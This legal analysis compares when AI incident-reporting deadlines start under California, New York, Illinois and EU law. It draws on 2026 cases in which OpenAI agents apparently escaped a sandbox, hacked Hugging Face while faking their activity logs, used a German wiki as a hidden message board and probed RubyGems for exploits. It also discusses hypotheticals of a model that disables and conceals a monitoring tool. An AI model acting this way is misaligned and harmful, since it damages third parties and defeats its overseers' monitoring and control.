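In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly* (1988), a woman sued over injuries from DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. She suspected by 1978 that somebody had wronged her, but she did not sue until 1981, when she still did not know which company had made the drug. The California Supreme Court held that she was too late because the one-year limit had started when she became suspicious. The court later limited this rule in *Fox v. Ethicon Endo-Surgery* (2005). It held that a patient's suspicion of her surgeon would not start the time limit for suing the maker of a surgical stapler if a reasonable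 investigation at the time would not have revealed that the stapler was faulty.

If the same approach applied to SB 53, a credible warning might start the 15 days before the developer had confirmed anything. This reading has some textual support. California's time limit for fraud claims runs from the "discovery" of the facts, and courts have long read that word to include what a diligent person would have found out. But the time limit for medical malpractice expressly includes what a patient "should have discovered" through reasonable diligence, so legislators can spell out a diligence standard when they want one.

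The suspicion rule probably doesn't apply to incident reports. The discovery rule gives injured people extra time to sue, since the limit would otherwise usually start at the injury. It is reasonable to end that extra time at the first suspicion, because the person then has a year or more to investigate before filing. A developer would have only 15 days from its first suspicion. It would often have to report before it knew whether anything had happened, and to explain why an event it could not confirm met the definition. Large developers receive many warnings, most of them presumably wrong, and Cal OES must review every report a developer files.

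The lawsuit cases' treatment of mistaken legal advice applies much better to incident reporting. In *Gutierrez v. Mofid* (1985), the court held that a patient's time limit to sue kept running despite a lawyer's bad advice that she had no case, because she already knew the facts. This supports the facts reading over the classification reading. A developer that knows what its model did should not get extra time because its lawyers thought the event was not reportable.

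The answer is less clear when a developer receives a specific warning and chooses not to open its logs, which would settle the question. A court might well treat that developer as having discovered what the logs contain, without holding that every suspicion starts the clock. That would be harder to justify if the developer had investigated promptly and reached the wrong answer.

### The readings applied to the Hugging Face breach

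The readings can put the start of the clock weeks apart. This example assumes that the Hugging Face breach was a critical safety incident because OpenAI's models deceived the company by faking their activity logs. OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the breach on 21 July 2026, and METR's findings about the logs became public in late August.

Under the facts reading, the relevant date is when OpenAI learned about the faked logs, because a break-in alone fits none of the four categories. If by 21 July it knew about the faking and the facts that demonstrated increased risk, its report was due by 5 August. If it first learned of the faking from METR in late August, the deadline fell in September. Under the diligence reading, the date depends on how soon a careful developer would have checked whether the logs were genuine, knowing that its models had broken out of their sandbox. Such a developer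 would very probably have checked before late August.

If California's clock starts only when a developer classifies an incident, it may never have started for OpenAI, because the company's witness was still unwilling to classify the breach on 10 August. If the clock starts when the developer knows the underlying facts, OpenAI might already have been five days late by that date.

### Guidance and amendments

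Cal OES has given developers little guidance on when the clock starts. *How GCs Can Get Ahead of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an undated article in Today's General Counsel, reported that the official reporting system was not yet available and that the office's website offered contact details in the meantime. The system has since opened. The Cal OES page that links to it quotes the rule on quarterly risk summaries in full but doesn't explain what counts as discovering an incident.

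The statute requires a report to include four items, among them the date of the incident but not the date the developer discovered it. A report with only those items would not show whether it was on time. Cal OES could ask for the discovery date on its form, and developers would then have to decide what "discovery" means.

A binding definition would be harder to get. The only regulations that the incident reporting section expressly authorizes Cal OES to make are ones designating federal laws, regulations or guidance whose incident reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer could then comply with the federal standard instead, which might start the clock at a different point. The Department of Technology's annual review doesn't cover the question either, since the Act asks it for recommendations on which developers and models the law should cover,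 not on incidents or discovery.

After the summer's breaches, critics of SB 53 focused mainly on which events it covers. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considered it a mistake that it had not covered the OpenAI hack. In August OpenAI asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", Engadget reported. An amendment that required developers to monitor their models more closely could make the clock start sooner without changing the word "discovering", because developers would learn of incidents earlier and would find it harder to claim that they did not know.

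## When does New York's clock start?

New York's RAISE Act gives a frontier developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The period usually starts when the developer learns facts that would lead a reasonable person to believe an incident has occurred, even if the developer doesn't believe it. A developer that has good evidence of an incident but sincerely doubts it can therefore miss the deadline. Under the most natural reading of "discovering" in California's law, that developer's clock would not have started.

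Under section 1422(3) of the General Business Law (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026), the 72-hour reporting deadline runs "from a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" (the determination trigger), or from the developer "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has (the belief trigger).

### What the developer knows and what it should conclude

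The belief trigger depends on which facts the developer has learned (the subjective part) and what those facts would justify believing (the objective part), not on the developer's own opinion.

Suppose that after the act takes effect, an engineer in New York reads a log at 9 a.m. on Monday and sees that a model has disabled a monitoring tool and hidden the change. On Friday the safety team concludes in good faith that the episode does not demonstrate a material increase in catastrophic risk. If the log alone would have led a reasonable person to the opposite conclusion, the report was due at 9 a.m. on Thursday, before the team finished its review. The team's good faith might persuade a court to set a lower penalty, but the report would still be late. The deadline would be the same even if managers heard about the log later, because New York courts generally treat a company as knowing what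 its employees learn in the course of their work.

The act's wording is stricter than a rule that starts the clock only once developers "reasonably believe" an incident has occurred. Under the act, the clock can start when the facts are sufficient for a reasonable belief, even if the developer does not hold that belief.

The act also refers to *a* reasonable belief, and reasonable people can disagree. If half the experts who read the log would call it an incident and half would not, both views are reasonable, so the clock has probably started even if the developer denies that there was an incident. The developer could argue that facts "establish" a belief only when they clearly favour it. No court has interpreted the phrase, and the act doesn't specify how likely an incident must be. New York's Criminal Procedure Law has a similar term, "reasonable cause to believe", which requires reliable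 evidence that an offence is "reasonably likely" to have happened. If courts applied that standard, a developer would have to report well before it had proof.

A disputed capability can change what a reasonable person would conclude about something that has already happened, even though the capability is not itself an incident. Suppose a developer learns on 1 February 2027 that its model has hidden a change to a monitoring tool. The developer's tests suggest that the model is poor at hacking, so the developer reasonably sees little added risk. On 10 February, outside researchers send detailed evidence that the model can break into power stations, which the developer disputes. If the evidence is strong enough that a reasonable person would now see the earlier deception as a sign of much greater risk, the 72 hours start on 10 February.

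Michael Borgia, a lawyer at Davis Wright Tremaine, pointed out in the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that the definition of catastrophic risk covers only "foreseeable" and "material" risks. This gives companies some flexibility to exclude risks they can plausibly call unforeseeable or immaterial, but the belief trigger limits it. The clock still starts if the facts justify believing that a risk was material, even if the company can plausibly argue that it wasn't.

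The belief trigger is much less effective against a developer that avoids learning the facts. The act counts from "learning" them, so evidence in a log that nobody has opened does not start the clock. As in California, the only check on this avoidance is a large developer's separate duty to follow its own safety framework.

### If the developer turns out to be right

It is unclear whether a developer breaks the law if it has facts that justify believing an incident occurred, decides not to report, and later proves that there was no incident.

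The act requires a developer to report "any critical safety incident", and the belief trigger is part of the deadline. Read literally, the trigger determines when a report is due but does not create a duty to report an incident that never happened. On that reading, the Attorney General would have to prove that an incident occurred. In a deception case, that means proving that the model's behaviour demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, which is the question the developer disputed.

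The act's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, described a broader duty. In the New York State Senate press release *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), they wrote that developers must report "any time they reasonably believe a safety incident has occurred." By that standard, a developer would have to report a justified suspicion even if it later proved wrong. This fits the purpose of a 72-hour deadline, since nobody can be sure that soon. But the literal reading follows the text more closely, and courts are often reluctant to extend a law that imposes penalties beyond its wording.

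Under the literal reading, a developer that doesn't report takes the risk that it is wrong about the incident. It can report the incident while disputing that it qualifies, although the act has no special procedure for this. The office's form must ask for the reasons the incident qualifies, so the developer would have to set out the facts, explain why someone might think they qualify, and say that it disagrees. It could amend the report later. The state's freedom of information law does not apply to these reports, which removes one deterrent to reporting. A more serious one is that the office must consider passing reports to the Attorney General, who can sue the developer.

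### Which trigger counts when both apply?

The law joins the two triggers only with "or", so a developer could argue that it may use whichever gives it more time. Suppose it learns enough to justify a belief on 1 March 2027 and makes a formal determination on 1 April. If it reports on 3 April, it has reported within 72 hours of the determination.

This argument should fail. Its best support is that another section of the act requires large developers to renew their disclosure statements after any of several events, "whichever occurs earlier," while the reporting provision omits those words. But accepting the argument would let a developer erase a missed deadline by making a determination, and the belief trigger would then rarely matter. Courts avoid interpretations that leave part of a statute with almost no effect. The report in the example was therefore due on 4 March, and the determination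 in April did not start a new period.

If the earlier trigger always controls, the determination trigger seldom changes the deadline, because a company normally has good grounds for believing in an incident before it formally concludes that there was one. It still has some use:

- A developer may make a determination on thin evidence. If it turns out to be right, its clock started with the determination, even though a reasonable person would not yet have been convinced.
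- A determination is easier to prove. If a company's safety committee records on 5 May that an incident occurred, the Attorney General can count from the minutes without arguing about what a reasonable person would have thought.

The determination trigger may have a third use. It doesn't specify who has to make the determination, whereas the belief trigger refers to facts learned by "the frontier developer". If the new state office could make the determination, officials could start the clock for a developer that still denied the incident. This reading is possible but not the natural one, because the developer might not know that its 72 hours had started. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) also takes the determination to be the developer's own.

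That briefing also advises companies to make sure their procedures can distinguish a technical bug from a critical safety incident in time to meet the 72-hour deadline. Under the belief trigger, companies will do some of that sorting after the clock has started. Marian Waldmann Agarwal, a partner at Morrison Foerster, told the Cybersecurity Law Report that companies may find 72 hours difficult because the period after something goes wrong is usually chaotic. The deadline is less difficult than it looks because the initial report is as short as California's. Explaining why the incident qualifies is harder when the developer's own staff disagree.

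### The 24-hour rule still depends on discovery

The act's most urgent deadline, 24 hours to warn an authority of imminent danger, starts when the developer "discovers" the danger, so the belief trigger doesn't apply. California's 24-hour deadline starts the same way, and neither state defines "discovers."

Suppose an AI agent has escaped its operator's control and injured a hospital patient. The developer has clear evidence of this, so the 72-hour clock is running. Outside researchers then warn that the agent is still active and can interfere with other patients' machines, but the developer sincerely believes it has shut the agent down. If "discovers" requires the developer to recognise the danger, it has no duty to call the police, even if a reasonable person would have believed the researchers.

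That reading is more likely in New York than in California, because New York's two deadlines are in neighbouring paragraphs and courts usually presume that legislators who choose different words mean different things. If facts sufficient for a reasonable belief were enough for the 24-hour rule, legislators could have repeated the phrase. The next paragraph gives the other side some support, because it lets a developer that "discovers information" after its initial report file an amended one, and "discovers" there seems to mean only finding something out.

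According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a developer that has made the 24-hour disclosure to the police must still report to the office within 72 hours. In the hospital example, the 72-hour report would be due anyway, and the office could pass it on to other agencies. But the report might arrive two days after a warning would have been most useful.

### How the belief trigger survived the negotiations

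The mismatch between the two deadlines probably arose because the final act combines text from two bills. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which Gounardes introduced on 27 March 2025, gave a large developer 72 hours from either "learning of the safety incident" or learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one had occurred. It had no 24-hour rule. The amended version the legislature passed that June, also published by the New York State Senate, kept both triggers.

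Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), her proposal gave companies 15 days to report and covered only incidents that had definitely taken place. Legislators won back the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief standard. According to the article, the legislature's own version required companies to report threats they believed to be imminent, but the bill the legislature passed contains no such rule.

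Hochul signed the June bill on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The bill she signed did not use the word "determination" in its reporting clock. However, her press release, quoted in the New York Law Journal (2025), told developers to report "within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred" and left out reasonable belief. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described the deadline the same way, and a comparison table in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) counted 72 hours "after determination." Anyone relying on these accounts would have concluded that a developer could delay the clock by delaying its own decision.

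The sponsors' press release, issued the same day, listed reasonable belief among the protections that went beyond California's law. It didn't explain the phrase's purpose in detail, but the negotiations make it fairly clear that legislators insisted that companies report before they were certain.

The amendment introduced on 6 January 2026 contained both triggers, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. It replaced "learning of the safety incident" with "a determination" and left the belief trigger's key words unchanged. The new wording gives the developer more control over the determination trigger, but the belief trigger usually starts the clock first. Some later summaries are still imprecise about when the clock starts. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* sets out both triggers correctly, but its comparison with California describes a window of 72 hours "following a critical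 safety incident", which would start before the developer knew of the incident.

Developers gained much more from the narrower definition of an incident. The sponsors' earlier press release on the New York State Senate's website gave the theft of a dangerous model as an example of what companies would have to disclose, but the final act doesn't make theft alone reportable.

### The department's older rule and its new powers

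The word "determination" may have come from the Department of Financial Services, which will run the new office. Since 2017, the department has required banks, insurers and other companies it licenses to report cybersecurity incidents. Its original rule, 23 NYCRR 500.17, set a deadline of 72 hours "from a determination that a Cybersecurity Event has occurred". The RAISE Act's determination trigger is almost identical. Since a 2023 amendment, the department's deadline has run from "determining" that an incident has occurred.

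The cybersecurity rule has no belief trigger, so the 72 hours start only when a bank determines that an incident has occurred. If a consultant tells the bank that hackers have entered its systems and the bank's own staff sincerely disagree, the 72 hours have not started. The rule gives the department some protection against deliberate delay by requiring notice "as promptly as possible", with 72 hours as the outer limit. After the first report, the rule is stricter than the RAISE Act, because a bank must update the department on material changes and new information, whereas an AI developer *may* amend its report.

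The department's experience with the cybersecurity rule will therefore be only partly useful. Its officials are used to asking when a company reached a conclusion, but under the RAISE Act they will also have to ask when the company should have reached one. Borgia called the department one of the country's most ambitious and aggressive technology regulators. Vivek Mohan, a partner at Gibson Dunn, expected it to enforce clear duties such as filing disclosure statements, but told the Cybersecurity Law Report that enforcement was harder to predict on questions such as what counts as a reportable incident.

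The office could answer some of these questions by regulation because, unlike Cal OES, it has a general power to make rules implementing the act. It could define "determination", list facts that normally justify a reasonable belief, or explain how developers should report incidents they dispute. It probably could not remove the belief trigger, because a regulation cannot override the statute.

The act also lets the office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. The act gives a non-exhaustive list of examples, which includes information about what happens after an incident. The office might use this power to require reports of credible outside findings about dangerous capabilities, even when no incident has occurred. Developers would probably object that this bypassed the legislature's narrow definition of an incident, and a court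 might agree.

The office does not appear to have proposed any rule on the trigger by early October 2026. The law firm Davis Polk called the office "as-yet-unnamed." The office's power to make rules takes effect with the rest of the act on 1 January 2027, so developers may have to interpret the two triggers without guidance when the first deadlines arrive.

### Illinois kept only reasonable belief

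Illinois also has an incident clock, which uses New York's belief trigger but not its determination trigger. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, enacted as S.B. 315 in July 2026, gives a frontier developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. The clock starts when the developer learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

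| Rule | Main deadline | Trigger | If the company has good evidence but sincerely doubts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Discovering the incident | Not started, on the most natural reading |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | A determination, or facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | Running, if the evidence would justify the belief |
| Illinois, S.B. 315 | 72 hours | Facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | Running, if the evidence would justify the belief |
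| New York cybersecurity rule | 72 hours | Determining that an incident has occurred | Not started |

The Illinois version avoids the argument about which trigger controls. It loses little by doing so, because a recorded determination would still be strong evidence that the company had enough facts by that date. But Illinois also copied the 24-hour rule, including the word "discovers", so none of the three states defines what triggers its most urgent deadline.

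It is less clear when Illinois developers must start reporting. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the date for a list of duties that includes incident reporting. The act sets that date for safety frameworks and independent audits, but its reporting section has no start date of its own. Large developers must file disclosure statements from 1 January 2027, and a cautious developer would be ready to report incidents by then too.

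## When do the European Union's clocks start?

The EU has two reporting regimes for serious AI incidents. The only one that applies so far requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report "without undue delay." Providers that signed the Code of Practice have 2 to 15 days from becoming aware that their model was involved in an incident. Once a signatory knows this, it risks missing the deadline if it delays reporting over a dispute about what the model can do, because the report is due anyway if the model did lead to the harm. A capability that has led to none of the listed harms doesn't start a deadline, even if everyone agrees that the model has it.

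The other regime covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring. Its deadlines, in Article 73 of the AI Act, don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

Once both regimes apply, one incident could fall under both. Suppose a company builds a tool for screening job applications on top of another developer's general-purpose model, and the tool rejects candidates because of their ethnicity. The company provides a high-risk system, so it would report to the national authority in the country where the incident occurred. The model's developer would report to the EU's AI Office. Each company's clock starts based on what that company knows, so the two clocks could start weeks apart.

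### Article 55 sets no number of days

Article 55(1)(c) of the act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents without undue delay. It doesn't specify what a provider must know before the clock starts. The provider's knowledge has to matter, because it can't report an incident it doesn't know about, but the word "undue" also makes the reasons for a late discovery relevant.

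Suppose a provider's logs contain evidence on 1 March that its model helped a man poison his neighbour, but nobody reads them until 1 June. The provider reports the incident on 2 June and argues that it acted as soon as it knew. The AI Office could answer that leaving the logs unread for three months was an undue delay. It could also argue that the provider failed to keep track of incidents, which the same provision requires. In California and New York, the second argument depends on a large developer's separate duty to follow its safety framework.

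Under the act, an incident or malfunction involving an AI system is serious if it results, directly or indirectly, in at least one of these harms:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU legal obligations intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, notes that this definition covers only AI systems. For models, the draft refers providers to the Code of Practice and to separate Commission guidelines.

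### The Code's stages

Commitment 9 of the Code implements "without undue delay" as a series of reports. The table gives the deadlines for the initial report, taken from the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| What the model's involvement led to | Days after the signatory becomes aware of that involvement |
|---|---|
| A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
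| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | 5 |
| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of obligations protecting fundamental rights | 15 |

These thresholds are much lower than the American ones. One person's serious injury is enough in the EU, but the man in the earlier example who used a model's instructions to put one person in hospital probably caused no reportable incident in California or New York.

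A serious cybersecurity breach isn't among the harms in the act's definition, and under the Code's glossary the act's definitions take priority. A developer could therefore argue that a breach is reportable only if it also leads to one of those harms. The better reading is that signatories agreed to report any serious breach, because the Code sets a separate deadline for breaches and doesn't require further harm. On that reading, the theft of a model's weights starts a five-day deadline in Europe, whereas in the two American states a deadline starts only if the theft leads to an injury.

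The initial report must cover the dates of the incident, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, what the developer has done in response, and what it recommends. The developer can leave the explanation of why the model produced the outputs that led to the harm to later reports, which are due at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution, which the Code defines as the point when the developer has adopted corrective measures.

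A developer that is still arguing about its model's capabilities can therefore file a useful initial report. Under the Code, it should note any missing information in the report. The recitals also state that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### Involvement and the causal link

The Code's trigger requires both that a signatory is aware the model was involved and that there is a causal link between the model and the harm. A signatory can be aware that the model was involved but doubt the causal link.

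Suppose police tell a signatory on 1 March 2027 that a man consulted its model before poisoning his neighbour, who is in hospital. The signatory finds the conversations in its logs the same day, so it is aware that the model was involved. But its own tests suggest that the model can't give working instructions for the toxin. It concludes that the man must have used a textbook and doesn't report the incident. In June, forensic tests show that he followed the model's instructions.

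The report was due by 16 March. The Code requires a report if the model's involvement "led to" the harm, or if the signatory establishes or reasonably suspects that it did. The first condition doesn't depend on the signatory's opinion. The 15 days run from when the developer became aware of the model's involvement, which was 1 March.

The developer could reply that "involvement" means a causal contribution, so it couldn't be aware of any involvement until June. That reading is hard to reconcile with the text, which treats involvement and whether it led to the harm as separate facts. The developer could also rely on an exception for "exceptional circumstances", a term the Code doesn't define. But disagreements about what a model can do are common, and the Code already allows incomplete reports.

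A developer that sincerely doubts whether anything happened, or whether its model was involved, has a much better argument. If the man had used a copy of the model on his own computer and the developer had no evidence of this, it wouldn't have been aware of its model's involvement. The Code's deadlines run from when signatories "become aware", and it doesn't mention when they should have become aware. It addresses carelessness through other commitments, including reviewing police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents.

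#### What counts as a causal link

A dispute about capability easily becomes a dispute about causation, because a model that can't provide working instructions can't have caused a poisoning by providing them. A developer may also accept that the instructions work but argue that the man could have found them online.

Under the Commission's draft guidance, a system's behaviour counts as a cause if "the harm in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. The link can be indirect, as when a system misreads a medical image and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. The draft applies to high-risk systems and explicitly excludes the reporting duty for general-purpose models. But the definition of a serious incident uses the same words, "directly or indirectly", so the AI Office might well apply the test to those models too.

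If it did, the developer's argument about online instructions would be weak. The poisoning "in its concrete form" happened on a particular day with a particular recipe. If the man had found and used another recipe a month later, that would have been a different poisoning. The argument would succeed only if he would probably have done the same thing at about the same time without the model, for instance because he already had the textbook open.

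The draft also limits causation to cases where people use a system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Asking a chatbot how to make a poison is foreseeable misuse. The developer would have a better argument if the man had needed an elaborate and entirely new technique to get past the model's safeguards.

#### Does reasonable suspicion override a denial?

In many cases nobody will ever prove whether the model led to the harm. Under the Code, the duty to report then depends on whether the signatory establishes the link or suspects it "with reasonable likelihood."

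A developer that reasonably suspects a link between its model and the incident can't escape the duty to report by saying it doesn't believe there was one. People can suspect something they think is probably false, so if the developer's staff put the chance that the model supplied the recipe at one in four, they suspect a link. An email in which an investigator writes that the recipe looks like the model's work would also make it harder for the developer to claim it had no suspicion.

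It is less clear what happens if the developer sincerely rules the link out but a reasonable person would not. New York's belief trigger covers that case, because it depends on what the known facts would justify believing. The Code refers to what *signatories* suspect, which suggests that somebody at the company must actually suspect the link. A regulator could answer that "reasonable likelihood" is an objective standard and that the recitals favour purposive interpretation. But the phrase reads more naturally as a limit on which suspicions count than as a substitute for suspicion.

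The table assumes that the signatory knows a listed harm occurred and that its model was involved.

| The signatory's view of the link | The model did lead to the harm | The model did not lead to the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably suspects it | Report due | Report due |
| Sincerely rules it out | Report due | No report due, on the most natural reading |

A developer that rules out the link has no duty to report if it is right, but its report will be late if it is wrong. Its good faith might then reduce a fine.

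The wording also creates a problem when suspicion arises late. Suppose the developer first becomes suspicious on 1 April, when outside researchers show that the model can give working instructions for the toxin. The 15 days still run from 1 March, so on a literal reading the deadline passed before the developer suspected anything. The AI Office would probably accept a report made promptly after 1 April, at least if the developer's earlier confidence was reasonable. If nobody had been poisoned, the researchers' result would not affect the deadline.

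### A capability without harm

The university team's finding about the pathogen doesn't start any of the Code's reporting periods, because it hasn't led to any of the harms the Code lists. The Code defines a "near miss" as a situation in which a serious incident could have materialised but didn't. The finding may not even be that, because a test by careful researchers seldom comes close to causing an incident.

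The finding could still reach the AI Office by another route. Signatories must reassess their safety frameworks if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the frameworks have become inadequate. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, gives the example of a model that has developed, or is likely to develop, materially changed capabilities. If the reassessment leads to an updated framework, the signatory must give the AI Office access to it within five business days of approving the update. But a signatory that disputes the finding may never approve an update, in which case the deadline never starts.

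The university team also has fewer official channels in Europe than in California or New York. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), the AI Office's complaints tool can't be used for complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers. There is an anonymous whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to a provider and a separate channel for companies that build on the provider's model, but a university with no connection to the provider doesn't qualify for either.

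### Providers that did not sign

A provider that didn't sign the Code must still comply with Article 55, which requires it to report serious incidents without undue delay but doesn't set a fixed number of days. Under the act, a provider that doesn't follow an approved code must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code.

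The Code's deadlines may still influence companies that have not signed it. The AI Office needs a standard for judging which delays are undue, and the Code is the obvious source. A non-signatory that took six weeks to report a death would have to explain why it needed more than four times the ten days a signatory gets. It could reasonably answer that it never agreed to that limit, and that the chapter describes itself as a guide for providers who "choose to rely on" it.

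Signing doesn't guarantee compliance either, because the chapter states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office could in principle call a report filed on the fifteenth day unduly late if the developer had everything it needed on the second day. The maximum fine for any provider of a general-purpose model is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

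### Article 73 and high-risk systems

Article 73 gives the provider of a high-risk system 15 days to report most serious incidents and 10 days to report a death. The limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several member states. Article 73 sets no separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches.

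Under the general rule, a provider must report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it *suspects* a link, and within ten days at most. So a provider that confirms on day three that its system caused a serious injury can't wait until day 15.

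The 15-day limit makes more sense if it starts when the provider knows about the harm and its system's apparent role in it, rather than when the provider accepts that the system led to the harm. The provider then has up to 15 days to investigate the link. A provider that disputes the link could argue for the later start, though the Code's wording makes this harder. A serious incident is, by definition, one in which an AI system led to harm, so the provider could say that it knew about the injury and knew its system was in use, but was not aware of a *serious incident* because it didn't believe the system was responsible. But once the provider accepts the link, the report is due immediately, so a 15-day limit that started then would have almost no purpose.

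The draft guidance repeats the phrase "becomes aware" without explaining when awareness begins, although a summary in Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* lists the moment when a provider becomes aware among the matters the draft explains. The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches also starts with awareness, but the draft doesn't adopt any of the guidance on that law.

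If a provider still doesn't know whether a disruption of infrastructure is irreversible when the two-day deadline arrives, the draft tells it to submit an initial report anyway. Only an irreversible disruption counts as a serious incident, so the Commission evidently expects some reports before a provider can be sure that the definition is met. The same reasoning could apply to an unproven causal link, though the draft doesn't extend it that far. Deployers, the organisations that use a system, have to tell the provider about a serious incident "immediately", which the draft interprets as within 24 hours. A deployer's message would give the authorities a dated record of what the provider had heard.

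The Commission consulted on the draft until 7 November 2025. Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none appears to have been published by October 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the document as a draft on a page that reflects the 2026 Omnibus, the law that postponed the act's high-risk duties.

According to Latvijas Banka, the Omnibus also postponed incident reporting. The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the sensitive uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems that are, or are safety components of, products already regulated under EU law. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page still gives the old date of 2 August 2026. Even if that date still applied to Article 73, it would make little practical difference, because the article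 covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until the later dates.

### What OpenAI reported in 2026

The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. OpenAI, which signed the Code in 2025, has already reported at least one incident. A Commission spokesman confirmed on 23 July 2026 that OpenAI had notified the Commission of the Hugging Face breach, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*.

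OpenAI probably notified the Commission on time. If the breach was a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had five days to report it after learning that its models were involved. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to Commission officials, OpenAI informed them before its incident became public. OpenAI therefore met the deadline unless it knew of its models' involvement before 16 July or its first message didn't qualify as an initial report.

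#### The German wiki

Accounts of a second incident conflict. Four security researchers found that between 11 May and 2 July, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, as their own message board. The researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, some of which also tried to exploit security flaws in the site.

ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reported on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, and presented the report as a response to the wiki episode. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported that episode. In the remarks ABC Color quoted, the spokesman didn't say which incident the report concerned. He may have meant the Hugging Face report.

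If OpenAI did report the wiki episode, it may not have had to. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and a dormant wiki full of agents' messages falls well short of serious harm to property. The strongest argument for a duty to report is that the agents' attempts to get past the site's security amounted to a serious cybersecurity breach, but that would require at least one serious attempt to have succeeded. Hennis also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership knew about the episode for weeks before discussing it publicly. If the episode was reportable, the deadline may have passed long before September, but the Commission wouldn't say when it received the report.

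#### RubyGems

The closest real case to a disputed capability involves RubyGems, an online software registry. On 11 September, independent researchers alleged that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged exploit attempts. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report.

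Euractiv presented this as a failure to follow the EU's rules, while acknowledging that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be. That failure is far from established. OpenAI accepts that its agents used RubyGems, and the dispute is about whether an incident occurred. A company that sincerely doubts there was a breach is not, in the ordinary sense, aware of its model's involvement in one. An unsuccessful attempt to exploit a flaw is at most a near miss, which has no reporting deadline. If the researchers could show that an attempt had succeeded and caused a serious breach, OpenAI would have five days to report it after becoming aware of it, and would find it difficult to claim ignorance after receiving clear proof.

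#### The first enforcement steps

The AI Office issued its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Such requests come before formal proceedings. One set covered security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents after the summer's breaches, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient. By mid-October, the Commission had not announced that it had found a violation or imposed a fine.

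Some lawyers doubt that the act covers these breaches, because they happened during evaluations. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. But a Commission official argued that the act can apply when a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. That argument is plausible, because a model attacking a real company's servers has left its test environment. The exemption is also a weaker defence for OpenAI because one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was not described as a pre-release model.

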